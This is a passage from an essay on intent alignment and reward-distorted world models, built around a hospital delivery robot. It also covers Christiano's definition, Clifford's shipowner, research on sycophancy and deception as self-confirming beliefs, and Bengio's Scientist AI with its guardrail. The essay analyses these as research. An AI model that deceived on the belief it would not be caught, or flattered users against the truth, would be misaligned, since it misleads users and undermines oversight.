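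Under this definition, an agent can also be aligned while mistaken about what its principal wants. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples believing that the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant still counts as aligned for trying to get what the employer wanted. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes many problems that he considers much less urgent and expects to need quite different techniques.

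He also calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what a "motive" is in an AI system. He argues that equating a motive with the training objective would be a mistake. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't generally try to maximise it. So training the robot's model on deliveries doesn't show that the robot is "really" trying only to deliver parcels.

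Christiano's post doesn't cover world models distorted by reward. The formula, three cases and two arguments below extend his definition to such models, and he may not agree with the extension.

### The definition as a formula

Let $U(s')$ be how good an outcome $s'$ is for the principal, and let $\hat p$ be the agent's model. The agent passes the test of intent alignment if its action $a$ has the highest expected utility for the principal under that model:

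$$a \in \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a')\,U(s')$$

The principal's loss, however, depends on the true probabilities $p$:

$$\text{Loss}(a) = \max_{a'} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a')\,U(s') \;-\; \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s')$$

The corridor robot passes the test but leaves the hospital 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 worse off per trip. Since $p$ doesn't appear in the test, an agent can pass it with any model. If a model predicted the same outcome whatever the agent did, every action would tie for best and any behaviour would pass.

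We can cover the case of the apples and oranges by counting the principal's preferences as part of the state. A mistake about them is then an error in $\hat p$. Everything the agent could get wrong now belongs to the model, and the test checks only that the agent weighs outcomes by what the principal wants.

*Belief-relative misalignment* means acting against the principal's interests while passing this test, because training made the model wrong. A robot that had met nobody in its first twenty trips might also underestimate the risk, but it would not be misaligned in this sense, because its mistake would come from limited experience. Correcting the prediction, as described earlier, would lower the training objective only if the mistake was a reward-favourable error.

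Such an error harms the principal only if the reward that trained the model differs from the utility $U$. If the two were the same, an error that raised the return would also benefit the principal, at least under the conditions of training. They differ in the corridor because the hospital changed the goal and kept the old model. The problem began as an ordinary mistake in the reward, but the mistake is now in the model, so correcting the reward alone doesn't remove it.

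### Two kinds of omission and one kind of error

An omission is harmless when the thing left out, such as the colour of the walls, affects neither the hospital's utility nor anything that leads to it. The model still gives every plan its correct value.

A worse distortion occurs when the training reward doesn't score something the principal cares about, so the model leaves it out. Suppose the robot bumps into empty trolleys on 20% of its trips down the laundry corridor and into patients on 10% of its trips down the ward corridor. Both cause the same slight delay, so a model trained on deliveries treats them as the same outcome, "bump". The hospital then adds a penalty of 100 for hitting a patient.

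Suppose half of the bumps on record involved patients. Without changing the model, the designers can at best assign every bump the average penalty of 50. The robot then calculates an expected penalty of 0.2 × 50 = 10 per trip for the laundry corridor and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the ward corridor, so it chooses the ward corridor. The true expected penalties are 0 for the laundry corridor and 10 for the ward corridor. The robot has the right goal, but its model can't represent whether a bump involves a patient, which the goal depends on. Correcting the goal doesn't add that information, so the designers have to retrain the model on records of what the robot hit, collecting them first if nobody kept any.

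With a reward-favourable error, the model includes the variable but gets its value wrong. The corridor robot's model does predict whether anyone will be there. If it puts the chance at $q$, a fast trip appears to be worth 9 − 110q, which is more than 7 whenever $q$ is below about 1.8%. The robot would make the same choice with any prediction in that range, so the hospital can't tell from the choice how wrong the prediction is.

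### The argument that goal-shaping is legitimate

The case for goal-shaped models runs as follows:

1. Every finite model leaves something out.
2. A model should leave out what is least relevant to the decisions it supports.
3. What is relevant to a decision depends on the goal.
4. So the goal should shape the model.

Some philosophers of science take a similar view of scientific models. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for its purpose, and that accuracy matters only as far as the purpose requires. A saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug can stand for the relative positions of three Lithuanian cities, and it would be pointless to ask whether the pepper mill resembles Kaunas. Too much accuracy can make a model harder to understand or use. Pesonen draws on model-based reinforcement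 learning to extend this view to the mental models that people use to plan.

A hospital robot's model almost certainly has to leave things out, although a model of a small grid world might not. The experiments with small networks somewhat support the idea that a model should omit what is least relevant. But this argument for omission doesn't extend to reward-favourable errors, which are false predictions about things the model includes.

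A defender could fairly reply that good scientific models are full of falsehoods. Pesonen also notes that idealised models often add features the real system lacks, which makes them false if taken literally, and the line between omission and falsehood is blurry. But scientists use background knowledge to interpret a model. Someone who uses a pepper mill to show where Kaunas is doesn't conclude that the city is made of wood. A planner usually has no such knowledge. It treats every prediction as fact and searches for the plans that look best if all the predictions are true.

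The word "goal" is also ambiguous. A model should omit what is irrelevant to what the principal wants, but in training, relevance depends on the reward. The conclusion therefore follows only to the extent that the reward covers what the principal wants. Pesonen's own standard supports this restriction, since it requires us to say who is using the model and for what. If the user is the hospital and one of its purposes is to keep patients safe, the corridor model is inadequate.

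### The argument that passing the test is not enough

The opposing argument also starts from how models are trained:

1. Training can preserve a prediction because it raises the reward, even when the data count against it.
2. The reward leaves out some things that the principal cares about.
3. So a model can be wrong about those things in ways that lead to harm.
4. An agent that plans faithfully for the principal with such a model passes the test of intent alignment.
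5. So passing the test doesn't show that the agent will serve the principal well.

The first premise is true of some training methods, including the one that produced Eysenbach and colleagues' optimistic models. But those distortions were mild and occurred in simulations, so we can't tell from them how common or serious such errors would be in a deployed agent. Selection by reward can also favor accurate models, because real reward depends on the facts and true predictions usually lead to more of it than false ones. The danger is limited to cases where a prediction's accuracy doesn't affect the reward or where a false prediction increases it.

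The second premise is hard to dispute, because designers can't list everything that matters in a hospital. The corridor arithmetic shows that the next two steps can both hold at once, but not how often they do.

Christiano could accept the whole argument. He doesn't claim that aligned agents are safe, and he allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake. He would then call the robot aligned but badly informed. This position is consistent, and the distinction is worth keeping because a robot with false beliefs needs different repairs from one that doesn't care about patients.

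But the argument weakens Christiano's reasons for treating mistakes as a separate and less urgent problem. Ordinary ignorance tends to shrink as an agent gathers data, but a reward-favourable error may persist however much data the agent gathers, and a stronger optimiser may find more such errors. Fixing them also involves changing what training rewards, which is a natural way to fix bad motives too. So the corridor robot's fault is formally a failure of knowledge, but it resembles a fault of motive in these respects. It seems reasonable to call the robot intent-aligned, as long as nobody takes that as enough reason to trust it.

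### Sincere belief and the shipowner

William Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* discusses a human version of this problem. A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages it has survived. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it leaves, and he collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths despite his sincerity, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, since what mattered was how he came by the belief.

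The comparison is imperfect, because the shipowner stifled doubts, while the robot never had any. Suppose instead that the shipowner hires a hundred honest inspectors and each year keeps the ones who let the most ships sail. The remaining inspectors have deceived nobody, including themselves. They want the passengers to arrive safely and pass only ships they believe are sound. But the passengers can't take much comfort from this, because the shipowner selected the inspectors for their leniency.

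Training on reward is more like this selection than like self-deception. It shifts the model's parameters towards predictions that earned more reward, and the agent may never represent the alternative. If anyone is to blame, it is the people who chose the training objective. But the risk to patients is the same whether or not the robot is to blame, and a test of the robot's intentions can't detect how its beliefs were selected.

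Clifford's own standard is too strict for this purpose. He thought it always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, which would rule out the optimistic models that help agents explore, even though experience can correct them. So besides the origin of a belief, we need to know whether later evidence can correct it and how much harm it could do first.

### Why the agent may not check

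An agent that is trying to help would presumably check whether its beliefs are true. Christiano makes a similar point about preferences. He says an aligned AI would decide whether to ask if someone prefers apples or oranges by considering how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. He adds that it could misjudge this too, for example by not realising when it is acceptable to interrupt.

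A distorted world model can directly cause those mistakes. Suppose an action gains 5 but has a 0.1 chance of also causing a loss of 100. The agent can first check for the danger, at a penalty of 1, and do nothing if it is present. Acting at once is worth 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5, and checking first is worth 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. If the model's probability of danger is $q$, these values become 5 − 100q and 4 − 5q.

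| Chance of danger in the model | Value of acting at once | Value of checking first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true) | −5 | 3.5 | Check |
| 0.02 | 3 | 3.9 | Check |
| 0.01 | 4 | 3.95 | Act |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | Act |

An agent whose model gives the danger zero probability has no reason to give up 1 unit of reward to check for it. The agent also skips the check at any nonzero $q$ below 1/95, or about 1.05%, so an estimate ten times too low is enough.

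A smaller penalty for checking helps if the agent's model assigns the danger a nonzero probability $q$. With a penalty of $c$, checking is better than acting at once when $95q > c$. If $q$ is zero, the agent skips every check that carries a penalty.

Uncertainty about the model helps under similar conditions. Suppose the agent gives 90% probability to a model with no danger and 10% to the true one. The average chance of danger is then 0.01, and the agent still doesn't check. It would check only if it gave the true model more than about 10.5%. If training has also shaped these probabilities, it may have made the true model's probability too low as well.

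Asking the hospital is a kind of check, but the agent uses the same model to estimate whether asking is worthwhile. Designers could require the check regardless of what the model predicts. The protection would then come from the rule, since the agent's wish to help wouldn't have led it to check.

### Whether a hidden state holds beliefs

So far, the robot's model has contained an explicit prediction about people in the corridor, which is natural to call a belief. It is less clear whether MuZero's hidden states count as beliefs. If one hidden state, with a value of 5, stands in for both outcomes of the hospital shortcut, we could say that MuZero falsely believes the delivery will be slow. But the training doesn't tie that state to slow deliveries, so we could just as well describe it as an average of the real outcomes.

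On a traditional view in the philosophy of mind, a belief has definite content that is true or false and depends on what the belief refers to. By this standard, MuZero's hidden states may contain no beliefs. The model's outputs are easier to judge, since a predicted reward of 9 is either right or wrong.

Pesonen holds that a model represents something if it lets its user draw useful inferences about it, and that definite reference isn't required. On his view, the model's smallest parts mean nothing until someone puts them together and uses them. Pesonen doesn't discuss MuZero, but his view suggests that its encoder, dynamics function and prediction heads together represent what leads to reward, although a hidden state alone represents nothing. MuZero would then have something like beliefs about reward, but if its model supports no inferences about injuries, it would have no beliefs about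 them, true or false.

Pesonen describes error as a mismatch between what the agent observes and what its model predicted, which leads to a similar result. If the model predicts nothing about injuries, an injury produces no mismatch. This may be a good account of how a brain learns, but the hospital needs a standard that compares the model with the world.

For agents like MuZero, the usual problem is likely to be a missing variable. The model contains no outcome in which a patient is hurt, so $U$ has nothing to apply to and the formal test has no clear answer. Christiano allows for something similar in very limited systems, writing that if an assistant can't even recognise its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. A capable game player could be in the same position with respect to patients. It would be wrong to excuse such an agent by saying that it meant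 well, since it had no intentions towards patients.

Researchers could look for beliefs inside the network. A decoder or a linear readout might show that the hidden states carry information about patients, but the planner might not use that information. The evidence would be better if altering the information changed the plan in the way a change of belief should.

### Why behaviour can't separate a false belief from a different utility

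Suppose the hospital can observe only what the robot does. The robot with the false model predicts a 1% chance of a collision and counts each one as a loss of 100, which makes a fast trip worth 7.9. A second robot correctly predicts 5% but counts a collision as a loss of only 12, which also makes a fast trip worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 12 = 7.9. Both robots drive fast, so the hospital can't tell from this behavior which one is misinformed and which one gives too little weight to harming patients.

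The ambiguity is general, because a planner uses probabilities and utilities only multiplied together. If an agent has a model $\hat p$ and a utility $U$, an agent with the true model $p$ would make exactly the same choices if its utility were

$$U'(s,a,s') = \frac{\hat p(s' \mid s,a)}{p(s' \mid s,a)}\;U(s')$$

This works as long as $\hat p$ gives no probability to outcomes that can't happen. The new utility is odd because it depends on the action as well as the outcome. If we assume that utility depends on outcomes alone, we can sometimes tell the two agents apart by testing them in varied ways. But the agent's choices can't confirm that assumption.

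Because people don't plan perfectly, an observer who wants to infer their preferences from their behaviour has to infer both a reward function and a planning method. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no policy has a unique decomposition into the two. A reviewer of the paper notes that one pair that fits the behaviour has a planner that optimises the exact opposite of the true reward. Neither a preference for simple explanations nor watching the agent in more environments reliably picks out the right pair. The observer also needs assumptions about what counts as good planning, which can't come from observation alone. An agent with a false world model is an imperfect planner, so the result gives reason to expect the same difficulty here.

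This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which shows how an observer can recover an agent's model from its choices. Their observer sets the agent's goals and assumes that the agent pursues them competently, so the observer can infer the agent's probabilities from its choices. The hospital could use the same method if it were sure that the robot was pursuing the goals the hospital set, but that is part of what it wants to find out.

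Designers can usually examine more than an agent's behaviour. If a robot has a separate transition model and reward function, they can read the predicted chance of a collision from the first and the penalty for a collision from the second. This is harder when one network produces both, and harder still if its hidden states have no fixed meaning.

The distinction matters when repairing the robot. Suppose the hospital wrongly concludes that the first robot's penalty for collisions is too low, and raises it. Once the penalty is above 190, the robot slows down in this corridor, but its prediction is still false. The exaggerated penalty offsets the false prediction here, but may not do so elsewhere. If the model had put the chance of a collision at zero, no penalty would have been large enough to slow the robot.

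### Self-confirming beliefs in agents that fit the data

Training a model only for accuracy would remove the incentive for reward-favourable errors, but agents can still settle into harmful false beliefs. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents that fit their data as well as they can but may be unable to represent the truth. They use the *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, an idea from economics. An agent follows a policy π, which determines the data it sees, and then adopts the models that fit those data best:

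$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \pi(a)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

Here $Q(\cdot \mid a)$ gives the true probabilities of what follows action $a$, and $Q_\theta$ gives the model's. An action is in equilibrium if the data from always taking it lead the agent to beliefs under which that action is the best choice. Reward affects which action the agent chooses, but it does not appear in the formula for fitting the model.

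One example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree or give an honest correction, and the user either approves or doesn't. In the agent's model, if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction must win it with probability 1 − θ, so the agent can't represent a user who often approves of both.

Suppose the user really approves of honesty 90% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time. An agent that always agrees fits θ = 0.6 and infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest fits θ = 0.1 and stays honest. An agent that mixes the two moves towards agreement if it agrees more than 80% of the time. An agent that could represent the true probabilities would choose honesty. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting behaviour for the restricted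 agent if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. If they approve of each less than half the time, the agent can switch back and forth indefinitely.

Another application is to an agent that can deceive for a large gain but risks being caught. It chooses by its own payoff, and its beliefs about the chance of being caught are limited to a certain range. A lemma in the paper shows that if the agent ever deceives, its belief moves to the point in the range closest to the true chance. If it never deceives, it has no data on what happens when it does, so every belief in the range fits equally well. This holds even if the range includes the true chance, so an agent can stay ignorant without any fault in its model class.

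In the experiment based on this application, the reward was 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for getting caught. Deception had the higher expected reward only if the chance of getting caught was below 90/200 = 0.45. The theory predicts that an agent will keep deceiving whatever happens to it if the range of chances it considers possible lies entirely below 0.45, and will stay honest if that range lies entirely above 0.45. If the range includes values on both sides and the true chance is above 0.45, honesty can last, but nothing the agent observes while it is honest rules out the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception.

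Xu and colleagues tested both applications on six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. In the sycophancy test, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct it. The model had access to its last ten choices and their scores, and its instructions were to maximise user satisfaction. Xu and colleagues varied the two approval rates over a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point.

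The results broadly matched the theory. The models were reliably honest when honesty usually won approval and agreement usually didn't. Many runs got stuck on agreement when both usually won approval, and the models switched between the two most often when both usually failed. But a simple habit of repeating what usually works and switching when it doesn't would produce much the same pattern, so the test doesn't show that the models held the false belief the theory assumes.

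In the deception test, the researchers set the models' beliefs with written instructions. Models deceived nearly every time when told to be confident that they wouldn't be caught, even as the true chance of being caught approached 100%, and almost never when told to expect to be caught, even when the true chance was zero. With instructions that allowed a range from 0.1 to 0.6, deception became less common as the risk rose, but it often continued when the risk was above 0.45.

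This shows that instructed beliefs can override ten rounds of contrary evidence in a model's context, but not that training produces such beliefs, because the experiment didn't change the models' parameters. The models may also have just been following instructions. The theoretical result, which is more relevant to world models, proves that an agent can fit its data as well as its model class allows and still settle on harmful behaviour, so training for accuracy is not full protection by itself. A richer model class and data on the neglected actions can correct these errors, but a reward-favourable error can persist despite both if the training objective continues to favour it.

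Xu and colleagues propose using such biases for safety by building agents that can't hold dangerously optimistic beliefs. For example, designers could prevent a risk-assessing module from predicting a chance of failure below some minimum. In the checking example above, a minimum of 2% would be enough to make the agent check. This deliberate distortion serves the principal, so a distorted model isn't always a reason for concern. But the designers have to know which risk to put a minimum on, and a minimum can't help with a variable the model lacks.

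The pessimistic agent in the deception game behaves well because it overestimates the chance of getting caught. It would deceive if the risk were low and it knew that. The corridor robot has the opposite fault, and would slow down if its belief were accurate. The pessimistic agent behaves more safely, but only the corridor robot is intent-aligned.

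## Keeping the learning of beliefs separate from reward

One remedy for model errors that increase reward is to keep reward out of the model's training. Designers would fit the model to observed outcomes and use reward to train only the planner and the value function. The model could still form self-confirming beliefs, but its training would no longer favour false predictions that increase reward.

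### Why the world corrects predictions but not actions

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that learning to act depends on a separate system that learns to predict. Any learner has to know which way to change, and Demski says that prediction gets this correction "for free". If the hospital robot predicts that the lift has room and then finds it full, it has seen the right answer and can move its prediction towards it.

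A robot doesn't get direct feedback on which action it should have taken. If a parcel arrives late after a trip of forty actions, the robot can't tell from the delay which action was at fault, and it never sees when the parcel would have arrived if it had taken the ramp instead. So the robot first learns to predict value, then favours actions that raised the predicted value over actions that lowered it. Many agents that researchers call model-free also do this, using a learned value function called a critic.

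Demski discusses two apparent exceptions. Policy-gradient methods can credit a reward to every action that came before it and let the mistakes average out. But the estimates are noisy, and he suspects the agent must keep returning to similar situations. Evolution selects directly for reproductive success, but an organism can't use that signal to learn within its own lifetime.

He concludes that we seem to need an "incorruptible" belief system, which learns only from prediction and whose output trains the acting part. His warning about corruption comes from John Holland's classifier systems of the 1970s, in which small rules passed credit to one another for helping to produce good outputs. Some parasitic rules collected credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. A belief credited whenever the agent succeeded might survive in the same way.

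Demski finds this arrangement inelegant because one part of the agent maximises accuracy and another maximises utility, which makes it look like two agents instead of one. Demski also objects that the agent cannot use practical concerns to decide what is worth predicting and how much computation to spend on it. A robot that learned its beliefs only for accuracy would have no reason to prioritise predicting the lift over the lamp.

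He offers the argument as conjecture, and it does not show that separation is necessary. A model can learn from reward, as in Nikishin and colleagues' method, which sends the return back through the planner into the model. The argument against this is that reward might corrupt the model. Learning from observed outcomes also has a limit, since they show whether a prediction was wrong but not which predictions were worth making.

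### When updating a belief requires a utility function

Demski's split assumes that an agent can update its beliefs without considering its goals. An ordinary Bayesian agent can do this, but an agent with *incomplete hypotheses*, which describe part of the world and give no probabilities for the rest, may not be able to.

Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two lifts, east or west, is broken, but has no probabilities for which. A dispatcher will send it to one wing at random, and it plans for the worst case. If parcels for the east wing are worth more, the worst case is a broken east lift, so when the dispatcher sends the robot west, it acts as if the west lift works. If parcels for the west wing are worth more, the worst case is a broken west lift, so when the dispatcher sends the robot west, it acts as if the west lift is broken. The hypothesis and the observation are the same in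 both cases, and only the values of the parcels differ.

The utility function enters through the choice of worst case. Let φ(μ), between 0 and 1, measure how well an environment μ fits the hypothesis, and let U be the agent's utility, also between 0 and 1. The worst case is

$$\mu^* = \arg\max_\mu \Big[\varphi(\mu) - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]\Big]$$

The environment μ* fits well, but even the best policy does badly in it. After an observation, the agent rates each possible continuation by how well it fits when everything that didn't happen is filled in from μ*. This rule keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made in advance.

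So a total ban on utility in belief updates would rule out this kind of cautious agent. But this agent's beliefs depend on utility because it plans for the worst, and it doesn't favour predictions that raise the return. Designers who want to prevent reward-favourable errors therefore need a narrower rule.

### Attention, data and conclusions

Reward can affect what a model attends to, which data the agent gathers, and what the model infers from the data. The third effect produces reward-favourable errors. Letting reward guide attention and data gathering would answer Demski's second complaint, if designers could stop it from affecting the inferences.

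Attention usually takes the form of weights on the recorded transitions:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w_i \log \hat p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)$$

If each weight depends only on the situation and the action, a model with enough capacity and data ends up with the true probabilities, because multiplying all records of one situation by the same number doesn't change which prediction fits them best. If the weight depends on the outcome, the fitted prediction becomes

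$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{w(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{x} w(x)\,p(x \mid s,a)}$$

In the ward corridor, the true chance of meeting someone is 5%. The table shows what the model learns under different weights.

| Weighting of the corridor records | Learned chance of a meeting |
|---|---|
| All records equal | 5% |
| Every corridor trip counts three times | 5% |
| Each meeting counts one fifth | 1.0% |
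| Each meeting counts twice | 9.5% |

Counting each meeting as a fifth of a record is enough to produce the false prediction that kept the robot at full speed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a classifier fitted by plain log-likelihood has no goal, but that artificially giving one class twice the weight of another already gives it a preference.

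Some value-aware methods don't keep beliefs separate from reward, because their weights depend on the outcome of each transition. Weighting transitions by their advantage favours outcomes that turned out well. VaGraM takes its weights from the value function's slope at the observed next state. This does no harm when transitions are nearly deterministic, as VaGraM's derivation assumes, but it can shift the model's predictions when transitions are random.

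Weights that depend only on the situation can also distort a model's conclusions if the model can't tell situations apart. The robot described earlier got on the lift in 11 of 20 tries during visiting hours and 29 of 30 at other times. A model without a variable for the time of day predicts a success rate of 0.8 at all hours. If the designers triple the weight of tries outside visiting hours because those deliveries earn more, the prediction rises to 98/110, or 0.89, which is even further from the 0.55 observed during visiting hours. Attention therefore distorts conclusions when the model's capacity is limited, which is also when attention is most useful.

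Designers can reduce the reward's influence on the model's beliefs by using practical concerns to choose its variables, then fitting its probabilities to unweighted records. In the hospital example, they would add the time of day as a variable. The model can still omit important distinctions, however. If designers consider only deliveries when choosing variables, the model may never distinguish patients from trolleys, even if they fit it to unweighted records. They have to base that choice on the hospital's concerns, which are broader than the reward.

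Choosing actions based on reward does not by itself change the true probability of each outcome after an action, but it does change how much evidence the robot collects and when it stops collecting it. Suppose the ramp is clear half the time. The robot abandons it for good if the first try fails, and otherwise makes nine more tries. It then estimates the chance at zero in half of cases and at 0.55 on average in the other half, so the average estimate is 0.275. The estimate is too low because the robot stops trying after an early failure, even though it records every outcome correctly.

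Keeping track of uncertainty makes this less harmful. If a robot starts by treating every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after one failure on the ramp it would estimate the chance at one third, with a 90% interval from about 3% to 78%. The wide interval reflects how little the robot has tested the ramp.

Letting reward guide a robot's actions is safer than letting outcomes determine which records survive. If four out of five collisions destroyed the robot's log of the trip, the chance of a meeting estimated from the surviving records would again be about 1%, even if training used no reward.

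### What observation prediction added to MuZero

Dreamer trains its world model for accuracy, but Mete and colleagues let predicted returns change the model by adding one loss term. The separation in such an agent therefore depends on its designers leaving out terms like that.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested the opposite change by adding losses that don't depend on reward to MuZero. The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames, then played levels they had never seen. The highest possible score is 1.

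| Loss added to MuZero | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Reconstruct the image | 0.57 |
| Pick out the true future frame from unrelated ones | 0.63 |
| Predict the agent's own future code | 0.64 |

The agent that learned to pick out true future frames matched plain MuZero's final score with a third of the data. A similar agent with no model scored 0.36. The two most helpful losses didn't require the model to generate images, so predicting events seems to help more than reproducing every pixel.

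Anand and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the model's codes back into images, without letting the decoder influence plain MuZero's codes. In *Chaser*, a maze game, plain MuZero's code held the character's exact position only at the current step, while the model trained with the reconstruction loss could predict the position over several steps. Plain MuZero's failure is surprising if a model needs only what the task requires, because the character's position surely matters to the task. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex, varied environments even the relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone.

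The advantage depended on varied data. The added losses barely helped with 10 training levels but helped a lot with 100 or more. Among agents that did equally well in training, those with the added losses generally did better on new levels.

Adding reconstruction to MuZero showed no clear benefit on new tasks, however. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, agents trained on 45 tasks and then attempted unfamiliar ones. Plain MuZero succeeded 17.7% of the time and MuZero with reconstruction 18.5%. After training on 10 tasks, the figures were 26.5% and 25.0%. Reconstruction showed no clear benefit after further training on the new tasks either. Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The data came from policies pursuing the old tasks, the reward losses may have made the model over-represent features that mattered to those tasks, and the agent still had to discover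 what the new tasks rewarded.

These experiments support training a model on more than reward. They don't test full separation, because the reward, value and policy losses shaped the model throughout. The Meta-World result is also consistent with the worry about data, since adding an accuracy loss can't provide data on things the agent never tried.

### A world model and a separate critic

A recent language agent separates the two jobs more fully. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train three components on top of one frozen language model: a policy that chooses actions, a critic that estimates the chance of success from a given state, and a world model that predicts the next observation. The components share no trainable parameters, and the world model's loss is computed only on text that the environment actually printed.

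During training, the policy proposes four actions at each step. The world model predicts what each would lead to, the critic scores the predictions, and training makes the best-scoring action more likely. The average score is also an extra training target for the critic. After training, the policy chooses actions without the world model or the critic.

To check that this works, Gao and colleagues tested a fixed policy on household tasks in ALFWorld, changing only how the agent picked among its four proposals.

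| How the agent picked an action | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, using an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, using a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, using the true next observation | 70.4% |

The world model predicted the next observation exactly 99.7% of the time when that observation followed from what the agent had already seen. When the observation revealed new objects, the prediction was exact only 26% of the time, because the history contains no information about what is inside an unopened cupboard.

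The critic was the weaker part. When one of two actions was better, it ranked that action higher only 57% of the time, though this rose to 71% when its two scores were far apart. Gao and colleagues therefore replay some episodes up to a random step, try a different action and compare the final outcomes. They give the critic's comparisons weight only if similar ones have recently led to better results. When a comparison misleads the agent, the outcome reduces that comparison's influence on training but leaves the world model's loss unchanged, so reward checks the critic's value judgements without altering the model's predictions.

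With a similar amount of real interaction, Gao and colleagues' agent completed 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% for PPO, a standard model-free method. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of science tasks, the agent completed 52.9% and PPO 39.3%. Improved versions of PPO did about as well as the agent on ALFWorld, but the best was 6.5 points behind on ScienceWorld. None of these baselines used a goal-shaped world model, so the results show that an agent with separate beliefs can perform well, but not that it outperforms one whose beliefs learn from reward. The agent's world model also still learns only from steps that the reward-trained policy chose.

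### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, takes separation furthest by removing the reward-seeking part from the core system. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a world model that generates causal theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Neither is supposed to have goals. The weight of a theory T, given data D, is

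$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

where ℓ(T) is the theory's length in bits. A theory that is ten bits longer than another must fit the data 1,024 times better to have the same weight. The system doesn't pick a winner but averages the predictions of all theories by weight.

Suppose two theories of equal length explain the corridor records equally well. One predicts that the corridor is always empty at noon, and the other predicts a 10% chance of meeting someone. A model that had to keep only one theory could end up with either, and even a slight influence from reward would favour the one that predicts an empty corridor. Keeping both theories and averaging their predictions gives a 5% chance of meeting someone, and leaves no choice between theories for reward to influence.

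The 2025 paper also proposes choosing experiments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. If the hospital's robot had tried the lift a thousand times and the ramp once, it would test the ramp next, regardless of the ramp's reward. A second copy of the system would screen out dangerous experiments.

Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing the idea, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, presented a formal safety argument. It sets two main conditions on the training of the central component, called the Predictor.

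One measure is to record what people write as claims rather than facts. A sensor reading may enter the data as a fact, but if a porter writes "the corridor was clear", the record becomes "the porter wrote that the corridor was clear". A porter who is praised for quick rounds might have a reason to write this even if the corridor wasn't clear, so the Predictor estimates whether it was from all the evidence. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating what people say, including text that expresses their goals.

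The other condition, *consequence-invariance*, is that training may depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior, never on what happened after someone used a prediction. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but nobody may adjust it or choose between versions of it based on whether those effects were good or bad. If the hospital later records the effects, a new training run can include them in a larger dataset.

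A guardrail outside the Predictor makes the decisions about risk. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail then queries the Predictor for the probability that releasing this number would cause harm, gets 30%, and withholds the answer. In a hospital delivery robot, the guardrail would check a proposed fast trip using a model that had never been trained on rewards for deliveries. The hospital could add a new kind of harm to the check without retraining that model, provided its training data covered that harm.

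The safety result bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause harm above a set threshold even behind the guardrail:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define $R_{\text{shell}}$ by grouping all possible Predictors by their training loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training has favoured any. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share. For illustration, if one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them, but it measures neither. LawZero says that the proposal's assumptions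 would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

The bound would not cover the corridor robot's mistake, because underestimating a single risk requires no coordination. Bengio and colleagues also exclude harms from honest errors caused by too little data or computation. Consequence-invariance would remove the incentive that kept the robot's estimate low, but it wouldn't ensure that the data were good enough to correct the estimate.

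### What separation costs and where reward gets back in

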